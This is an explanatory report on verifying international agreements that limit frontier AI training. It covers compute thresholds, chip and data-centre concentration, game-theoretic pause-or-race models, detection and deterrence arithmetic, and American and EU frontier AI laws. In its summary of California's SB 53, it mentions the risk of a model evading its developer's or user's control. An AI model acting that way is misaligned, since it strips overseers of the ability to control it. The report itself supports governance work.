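# Verifying AI development across borders: what domestic oversight can achieve and what it cannot constrain globally

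## Disclosure, accountability and limits on global AI development

Verifying AI development means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement to limit or supervise it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count only a handful of research papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025, whereas nuclear arms control has had decades to refine its methods. So far, governments have mostly regulated companies under their own jurisdiction rather than verifying international agreements. Whether those rules also restrain development in other countries is a separate question.

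Transparency here means that developers disclose information about their models, risks and incidents to the public or to a government. Accountability means that an authority can check a developer's conduct and impose consequences for it. A global constraint is a limit that holds for every actor able to do the restricted thing, in any country. The same rule can be designed for any of these purposes. This section uses an invented rule as its example, which bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP without an outside safety test. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The threshold is realistic, since California's law on frontier AI also uses it.

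A government could limit its rules to disclosure, requiring any company that trains a model above a set threshold to state whether an outsider tested it and what the tester found. This would be useful because companies volunteer less information than they used to. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. But a company could comply by publishing the sentence "nobody tested this model", and if it published a false account of a test, readers would have no way to check it.

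If the government has a regulator that can demand the company's records, fine it or stop the run, the company can be punished for skipping the test. A footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification suggests that such oversight may be comparatively easy, because domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could kill everyone.) But the regulator cannot reach a developer in a country without the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that if a badly secured AI system would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, a state that takes care alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same danger from other states' systems.

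The rule constrains development globally only if every state able to host such a run imposes it and believes that the others do too. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states will often refuse to bind themselves unless their counterparties are similarly bound. An agreement is also unlikely to change much if nobody can detect a breach. A national regulator checks a company and has the courts behind it, whereas a foreign verifier checking compliance may face a government that is itself hiding the run.

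Even a perfectly verified limit would guarantee only that someone ran the test. Baker and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether "fewer than X operations" or a pass mark on an evaluation corresponds to the danger that worries policymakers.

### How a frontier model is made, and why proposals count chips

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using large amounts of text and other material. Leading models have been trained on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words), in some cases for more than a hundred days. Inference is the use of the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplication and addition, which specialised chips perform in parallel, with thousands of them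 linked together in a data centre. This capacity is called compute.

Training a large model is expensive, but its weights are a file that is cheap to copy. Harack and colleagues estimate that creating the largest models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a developer has released a large model's weights openly, others can modify it and run it on a small scale on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. In October 2026, *Leading AI companies*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI, put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. A limit on training therefore has to work before the weights exist, or at least before they leave the developer's control, because counting data centres afterwards cannot recover them.

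This is largely why verification proposals centre on compute. A verifier could in principle track any ingredient of a model, but datasets and algorithms take up very little physical space, and electricity has so many other uses that tracking it would mean intruding on much of the economy. AI chips are physical objects with a fairly narrow use, and they come from few suppliers, so a verifier could begin counting them at the factory. MIRI adds that the most capable models tend to be trained at the largest scale, which makes training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

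Limits on compute are imperfect. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the level of danger it was set to mark. Harack and colleagues concede that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones, so an agreement would have to cover them or limit what they can do. Most chips that run AI can also train it, so knowing where the chips are is not enough to establish how they are being used. Baker and colleagues do not think that a limit at a specific amount of compute can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way of supervising the frontier, which would give others time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

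### The arithmetic of 10^26

A training run's length is its total number of operations divided by the number of useful operations the cluster performs per second. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, does 1.2 × 10^19 a second. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days.

The assumed speed of a single chip, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, is roughly right for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and is still the unit in which the industry counts computing power. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia gives Huawei's latest chip a peak of 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, about half that of an H100, so the H100's peak is near 2 × 10^15. Moving to 16-bit arithmetic roughly halves that to about 10^15, and the 4 × 10^14 figure assumes that the chip achieves 40% of this lower peak. Chips fall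 short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data, and the waiting gets worse as a cluster grows.

| Chips (H100 class) | Useful operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^17 | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 | 289 days |
| 30,000 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10^19 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10^20 | 2.9 days |

The table holds the 40% constant, which makes the largest clusters look faster than they are. There is also a practical minimum cluster size, because Epoch AI estimates that the field moves too quickly for runs longer than about nine months to be worth doing. On these assumptions, a developer needs something over 10,000 H100s to reach the threshold in that time. A cluster of 30,000 would have cost about a billion dollars at the H100's release price of $34,000, and at around 1,000 watts a chip it would draw some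 30 megawatts before cooling. That requires a large industrial site, which a university laboratory would not build unintentionally.

Fewer of the newer chips are needed, though. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined performance, on paper, of 23 million H100s. At that average, fewer than 8,000 would match 30,000 H100s, while it would take about 51,000 Huawei chips. A verifier who counts chips therefore also needs to know which models they are.

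The threshold is also getting easier to reach. Grok-3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about five times that amount, also by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These are extrapolations with wide margins (the low and high scenarios for 2027 are 10 and 80), but the count rises in every scenario, so testers would have many more models to test unless the threshold is raised.

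### Where the developers, chips and data centres are

How much one country's law can achieve alone depends on how much AI development happens there, and much of it now happens in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 30 from Chinese ones, 5 from South Korean ones, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

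Development of the most capable models is even more concentrated. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. An American law on frontier training would therefore have covered the first model to reach each new level but not the Chinese model that matched it about seven months later, while the same law in France would have covered very little.

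Some governments with few leading AI developers of their own have a strong hold on the chips that developers elsewhere can buy. Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* identifies two further chokepoints: high-bandwidth memory, which comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Huawei, which American export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

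Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's figure. That is still plenty when measured against the invented rule, since on paper it would equip 29 clusters of the 30,000-chip size. China's chip shortage slows its developers but does not prevent them from carrying out a 10^26 run.

A deal between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily cover everyone either. By the customs estimate, all other countries have about 18% of compute, or around 3 million of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI estimated worldwide. Much of it is scattered among many owners, and far fewer places could host such a run than dividing the 3 million by the size of a run would suggest, but there are probably some.

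According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. A reporting duty that applied only to the developer, or only to the data center's owner, would therefore leave out one of the two parties. Baker and colleagues propose that both report.

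### Declared and undeclared activity

Verification starts with those reports. Declared activity is whatever the inspected state reports to the verifier, and undeclared activity is whatever it leaves out. Baker and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the declared activity is as described and within the rules, and whether there is any undeclared activity. They then subdivide these questions.

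Under the hypothetical rule, a state might declare a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold, when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^26. It might declare that 30,000 chips were used to serve a chatbot over the summer when they were used for training. Or it might accurately report a run above the threshold and hope that nobody noticed the missing test. In each case, the verifier has a claim to check and knows which machines to examine. With undeclared activity, the verifier has neither and must become confident that no such activity exists. The chips may be in a known data centre whose logs omit part of their work, or in a building that appears on no list.

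The number of chips in use makes verification difficult. By the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and over that year it divided its compute about evenly between research and inference. Thirty thousand chips are less than 2% of that total, so a verifier who could account for 98% of the company's machines might still miss a run that broke the rule. The five largest developers that Epoch AI tracks were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total, so monitoring only those developers would leave most of the world's chips unchecked.

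A state can learn some of this through unilateral monitoring, which uses satellites, intelligence or public data and does not need the other state's cooperation. Harack and colleagues think such monitoring can show the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power, and make hidden sites riskier to build. They do not expect it to reliably reveal which computations the chips perform. For that they look to cooperative verification, such as inspections or devices inside the data centre, which needs the inspected state's consent. Consent is hard to get because access that proves compliance may also expose model weights, algorithms or military work, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

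A forbidden run could also be spread across several sites. Ten data centres with 3,000 chips each have the same raw capacity as one with 30,000, if the links between them are good enough. Harack and colleagues assume for safety's sake that they will be, with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, a verifier has to check smaller data centres as well as the largest ones, and work out whether computations in different places and at different times belong to the same model.

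## Theory: when restraint by one state spreads, and when an agreement can hold

Whether a state gains by restraining its own AI developers depends partly on what its rivals do, and game theory is the usual tool for analyzing this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a simple game in which two states each choose to pause frontier development or race. Survival is worth 1 to each state and control of the technology is worth 4. Two states that make the same choice expect to split control equally, while a state that races alone takes all of it. A catastrophe would reduce both values to zero, and its probability is 10% if both states pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing reduces a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and the same calculation with other inputs gives the rest of the table.

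| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| A races | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1.0, when each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, since nobody knows what control of AI is worth to a government, but any payoffs in the same order would lead both to race.

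In this table, a state that pauses alone halves the risk of catastrophe, from 40% to 20%, but still ends up worse off. The halving is an assumption that may not hold, because a pause in one country frees customers, investors and engineers to go elsewhere. If they allow the rival to do twice as much development, the risk may stay at 40%. The state that paused then gets 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the total amount of development is unchanged because it has moved abroad.

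Researchers disagree about whether the payoffs come in this order. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends it, arguing that rival states value relative capability above safety, so a state that pauses alone loses security at once, while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow the harm from losing control of a superintelligent AI to exceed the benefit of building it first. Their formulas can be applied to a case with two equal rivals, a winner who takes everything, a 15% chance that a racing winner loses control, and little uncertainty about whether the technology is possible. Each state then prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, but it will pause against a racing rival only above about 8.9 times that value.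 Between those thresholds, both states want a mutual pause, but each needs assurance that the other will pause. Verification then has to provide only that assurance, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it also has to remove each state's incentive to cheat even when the other pauses.

### When restraint by one state reduces the total

If a state that holds most of the world's compute cuts back on training, other states will find it hard to make up the difference. If training is proportional to compute and the United States idled half of its 72% share, the rest of the world would have to more than double its own training to compensate. If a country with 2% of the compute idled half of its share, an increase of about 1% elsewhere would be enough. The US estimate holds only if the owners of the idle chips do not sell or rent them to developers abroad.

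A long lead buys time as well, and usually more than its length suggests. In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research, at a steady rate a, and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the leader halts with a gap of g, the follower catches up after

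ln(1 + δg/a) / δ months.

A follower that is six months behind and gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In Gan's fuller simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a mutual pause of the same length, which cuts it to 27%.

Gan took many of the inputs behind those percentages from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are judgments rather than measurements. The results also assume that the danger ends once one state completes the transition to AI that outperforms top human experts. If both programmes run to completion, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%, not 7%.

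A domestic rule can raise the global risk. Gan separately simulated two rules, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk and a requirement that the leader do its research with older models. Each made the leader's own systems safer, but the global risk rose from 80% to 97% with the ceiling and to 87% with the older models. Both rules slow the leader late in the process, when capability is already high and an unrestrained follower can catch up.

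A leader's restraint slows other developers more if they copy its models or depend on its exports. In the simulation, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as a shortage of imported chips might, adds 1.5 months. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that this gives any single state enough leverage to set the rules. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that kept producing competitive models despite American chip controls. The two positions are compatible, because a few extra months may give a leader valuable time for safety research without giving it anything close to control over what the follower does.

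A leader might pause alone out of self-interest. One example is a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with the other settings unchanged, it pauses even against a racing rival once losing control would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses alone and its chance of winning drops to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, because in this model only a win by the racing laggard then carries any risk.

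A state also has less reason to race if the harm falls mainly on its own country, as it would with a faulty system that only domestic hospitals use. Suppose that racing does an extra 1.0 of damage to the state that races. In the payoff table, racing against a pausing rival is then worth 2.2 instead of 3.2, less than the 2.5 from pausing, and racing against a racing rival is worth 0, less than the 0.6 from pausing. Any local harm above 0.7 makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. A government facing harm of this kind can regulate at home without waiting for other countries, but a danger that crosses borders leaves it with the original dilemma.

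### What it takes to deter cheating

Where the dilemma remains, an agreement helps only if it makes cheating a bad bet. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the verifier catches it in time, and p the probability of timely detection, with both G and L measured against the payoff from complying. On average, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL. That is negative when

p > G / (G + L).

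The verifier has to catch more than half of all violations if G = L, and more than three quarters if G = 3L. With Gan's payoffs, a state that cheats undetected gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. If it is caught, both states return to the race and the cheat loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. A detection probability of 32% is then enough.

So verification can deter cheating without being close to perfect. But if the probability of detection, p, is 32%, a state that cheats anyway will go undetected 68% of the time. A government that cannot tolerate even one successful violation will want a much higher p than the formula gives.

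The formula is also only as accurate as the value assigned to L, which depends on what the other side would do after catching a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a cheat expects to lose only a ninth of what it could gain, p has to exceed 90%. The literature on AI verification offers less on responses to violations than on detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement mechanisms, acknowledges that it stops at detection and does not specify what response would deter violations.

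In Gan's game, the leader threatens to resume development if the follower breaks the pause. The threat is credible because the leader does better by racing (1.0) than by continuing to wait while the follower advances (0.6). It can lose credibility if racing is dangerous enough. When Gan puts the simulation's much higher catastrophe risks into the game, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The belief that racing would be catastrophic, which leads some people to support a pause, therefore also weakens the threat that sustains it. A milder penalty, such as loss of market access, might be more credible.

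### Detecting a violation in time

Detecting a violation helps only if the time needed to detect it and respond is shorter than the time the violator needs to benefit from it. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues in War on the Rocks (2026) that a regime that finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Under the invented rule, a verifier that needs 45 days to notice an untested run and 30 days to get it stopped would stop the 96-day run on 30,000 chips three weeks before it finished. If the violator uses 100,000 chips, the run finishes in 29 days, before the verifier notices it.

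The time available to detect a violation can shrink even while everyone complies. In Gan's simulated pause, both states stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. The later a secret programme starts, the sooner it catches up with the paused leader. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. A verification system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

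Faster detection costs more, and at some point it costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

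The dates are uncertain because Gan treats overtaking a paused rival as decisive in itself. In the simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats is overtaken but still reaches the final milestone first. The general pattern seems more reliable. It gives negotiators a reason to limit the growth of compute as well as its use, because the agreement holds for only 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

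### False alarms

A verifier can also accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose that 10% of states cheat, and that a test catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of compliers. In 1,000 checks the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Complying | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Of the 135 flagged states, 90 (two in three) are guilty. This proportion depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only 1% of states cheat, just 15% of those flagged by the same test will be guilty. So when a treaty works well and few states cheat, most accusations will be false.

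False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the verifier punishes every state it flags, a compliant state loses L in 5% of cases, and the detection probability needed to deter rises to (G + 0.05L)/(G + L). For G = L, this is a small increase, from 50% to 52.5%. Repeated testing matters more, because if the verifier tests every month and the errors are independent, a state that complies all year still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

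One remedy is to check again before accusing anyone. A second independent test of equal accuracy would confirm 81 of the 90 guilty states and only about two of the 45 innocent ones, so a confirmed finding would be right 97% of the time. But nine more violators would escape, violators would gain time, and the second check would probably require closer access to the site than the first.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

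States often refuse inspectors that access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the difficulty is a transparency-security trade-off, in which some of what inspectors learn would help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race. They argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole reason states make so few agreements, because enough inspection would expose any cheating.

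In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. The potential armer chooses whether to admit monitoring, which raises the probability that the watcher will detect an attempt to arm. A deal is possible only if this probability reaches a certain minimum, called the transparency requirement. The minimum is higher when the new weapons would arrive quickly or greatly change the balance of power. If satellites and spies are good enough to meet it, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the potential armer has to admit monitoring, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. The watcher must not learn so much that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement.

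Suppose a state needs a 60% chance of detecting violations to be assured that the other is complying. If the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a 70% chance, a deal is possible. If it can safely allow only enough for 50%, no level of access is both sufficient and safe, even though both states would be better off with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons, in the arms talks between the world wars and in the Cold War.

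Their most surprising result is that two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if monitoring revealed compliance and nothing else. This is the theoretical argument for investing in inspection methods that protect secrets. It holds only for states that would gain from a deal, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* observes that both sides have to be open to one in principle before enforcement is worth discussing.

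Coe and Vaynman's model omits the cost of running inspections, which Gan's includes, while Gan's omits the loss of secrets. Neither model accounts for false alarms. Both therefore probably overstate the room for a real agreement.

### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the differences with two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, based on the technology's physical features, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state could convert it from one use to the other. When the uses are hard to tell apart, a verifier has to inspect more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and wider use means that an inspection reveals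 more unrelated information.

| | Few uses (niche) | Many uses (integrated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits are possible if inspection stays light, as with warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Limits are possible with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear material | The "dead zone", as with cyber weapons and drones |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Five fell into the dead zone for at least part of their history, and of those only biotechnology had an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The test did not cover AI chips or data centres, because they excluded components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. They also apply their scheme to AI, but this is an extrapolation from the cases they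 tested.

A 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues places AI in the dead zone and rejects an "IAEA for AI", a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It argues that states accepted nuclear inspections because a power station reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Inspecting a general-purpose AI model could expose algorithms, training data and plans for using the model across the military and the economy.

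This argument is persuasive for an agreement that bans military AI and permits civilian AI. A limit on training runs is different, because the verifier needs to tell a run above 10^26 FLOP from a smaller run or a chatbot service, but does not need to know whom the model is for. A large data centre is fairly easy to identify from its size and power supply. The workload inside is much harder to distinguish, since most of the chips can do both training and inference. Data centres are also highly integrated, because one cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

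A cap on the number of chips or large sites therefore looks more like a limit on warships, while a cap on workloads is close to the dead zone unless the verifier can check the workload without seeing everything around it. Daley makes a similar comparison in War on the Rocks, placing training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology plants. A ban on research would be harder still because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, research needs relatively few chips.

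Governments can change some of this by choosing where to put facilities. If military work stayed in separate buildings, inspectors at a commercial training site would come across fewer secrets. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. But the military buildings would then need some other form of checking, or they would become the natural place to hide a training run.

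### Whether better monitoring also leaks more

Daley, in War on the Rocks, argues that better technology will only partly resolve the trade-off between how much verifiers learn and how much they intrude. To establish that a run stayed below a threshold, a verifier might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and records of how busy the machines were. From these it could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. AI makes such inferences easier, and a verifier can store the data and analyse it later with better models. Daley expects a loop in which the inspected state fears these inferences and restricts access, which leaves the verifier less certain and leads it to ask for still more access.

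To remedy this, he proposes a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the compliance signal from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough. Nuclear researchers have pursued something similar. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a way to authenticate a warhead from neutron counts alone, without recording the detailed spectrum that might reveal its design.

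Optimists reply that computers are unusually well suited to this kind of separation. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where software could examine confidential records and release only the result. They think that rules for data centre computations are not verifiable today but could become so within a few years of serious effort. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a design that controls what information leaves the site without relying on chips that both sides trust. In principle, cryptography can go further. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a claim while learning nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. It also notes proven limits on how efficiently anyone can check some kinds of computation, even with no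 secrets to protect.

The reply is strongest on model theft. If 100 data centres each answered one yes-or-no question a day, the answers would reveal at most 36,500 bits a year, which is less than five kilobytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, so nobody could extract it through those answers. But a few kilobytes can hold a useful timetable. If a state must declare every large run in advance, its rival learns when the runs start. No filter can hide this, because the agreement requires the state to disclose it.

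Daley grants that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, and he cites work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He thinks it unproven that a whole monitoring regime could do the same against a hostile state. That caution seems right, but his loop is less inevitable than it sounds. A rival can get some of the clues he worries about, such as satellite images, hiring and scientific publications, without any agreement, so only the additional leakage counts against signing one. Better analysis also improves unilateral monitoring, which reduces the access a verifier needs to request. So the minimum access needed for assurance and the maximum that is safe to grant may both fall, and nobody has measured which falls faster.

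A more basic limit of confidential computation is that it protects only workloads the inspected state has declared. It cannot show that an unlisted warehouse contains no chips. If a satellite image or a tip raises suspicion, inspectors may have to go inside, and cryptography cannot limit what they see there.

A filter also cannot determine how much certainty is enough. Opponents of a treaty may believe that a state would gain nine times as much from an undetected secret run as it would lose if caught, and so demand a 90% chance of detection. Supporters who think the gain and loss are equal would settle for just over 50%. Daley warns that opponents can turn such disagreements into demands for inspections so intrusive that the other side is bound to refuse. He proposes that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies test candidate systems before negotiating positions harden. They would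 use attack scenarios agreed in advance to measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

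## What domestic AI laws require and how they have been enforced

Domestic law is a fair test of how much an authority can learn about AI development under favourable conditions, because courts can enforce a national regulator's demands.

California enacted the first of three similar American state laws in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers any "frontier developer", one that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and other material changes count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

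A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

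It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risk from models it uses internally. A company can use a powerful model for months before selling it, and a rule that applied only at release would not cover that period.

According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could satisfy the requirement about outside evaluators with the sentence imagined earlier, "nobody tested this model", if it were true. If it were false, the state could fine a large developer, unless the developer had made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

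The law makes a company's own promises enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives a cautious company a reason to write a vague framework, because vague promises are hard to break. But the company must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so outsiders can see if the framework gets weaker.

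A fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by concealing a problem and would lose only the fine if caught. By the deterrence formula above, the state would have to catch more than 91% of such cases. Bad publicity and private lawsuits would also hurt the company, so the required share is probably lower. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information and report incidents, but the fines do not apply to them.

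SB 53 does not require a developer to announce a training run, report how much compute it used or identify the data centre. California would have to collect that information some other way. These missing requirements are the larger gap for anyone hoping to build an international limit on domestic law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill covered only models that both crossed the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The final version uses California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

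The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York can also fine a large developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could later ask for information that California does not collect.

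New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, not the model. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, describes as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and show it everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of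 the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Company filings and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audit rules address the transparency-security trade-off on a small scale. To protect its secrets, a developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor can therefore see more than the state, which receives only a redacted report. A similar arrangement could interest two governments that want assurance without handing over files, but both would have to trust the auditor, and in Illinois the company chooses and pays the auditor.

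The auditor's job is also fairly narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Illinois law's requirements on frameworks, disclosure and internal controls, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives an authority stronger powers. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, including the training compute, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The cluster of 30,000 chips described earlier would reach that threshold in under ten days. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents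 without undue delay.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and call on a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Its fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

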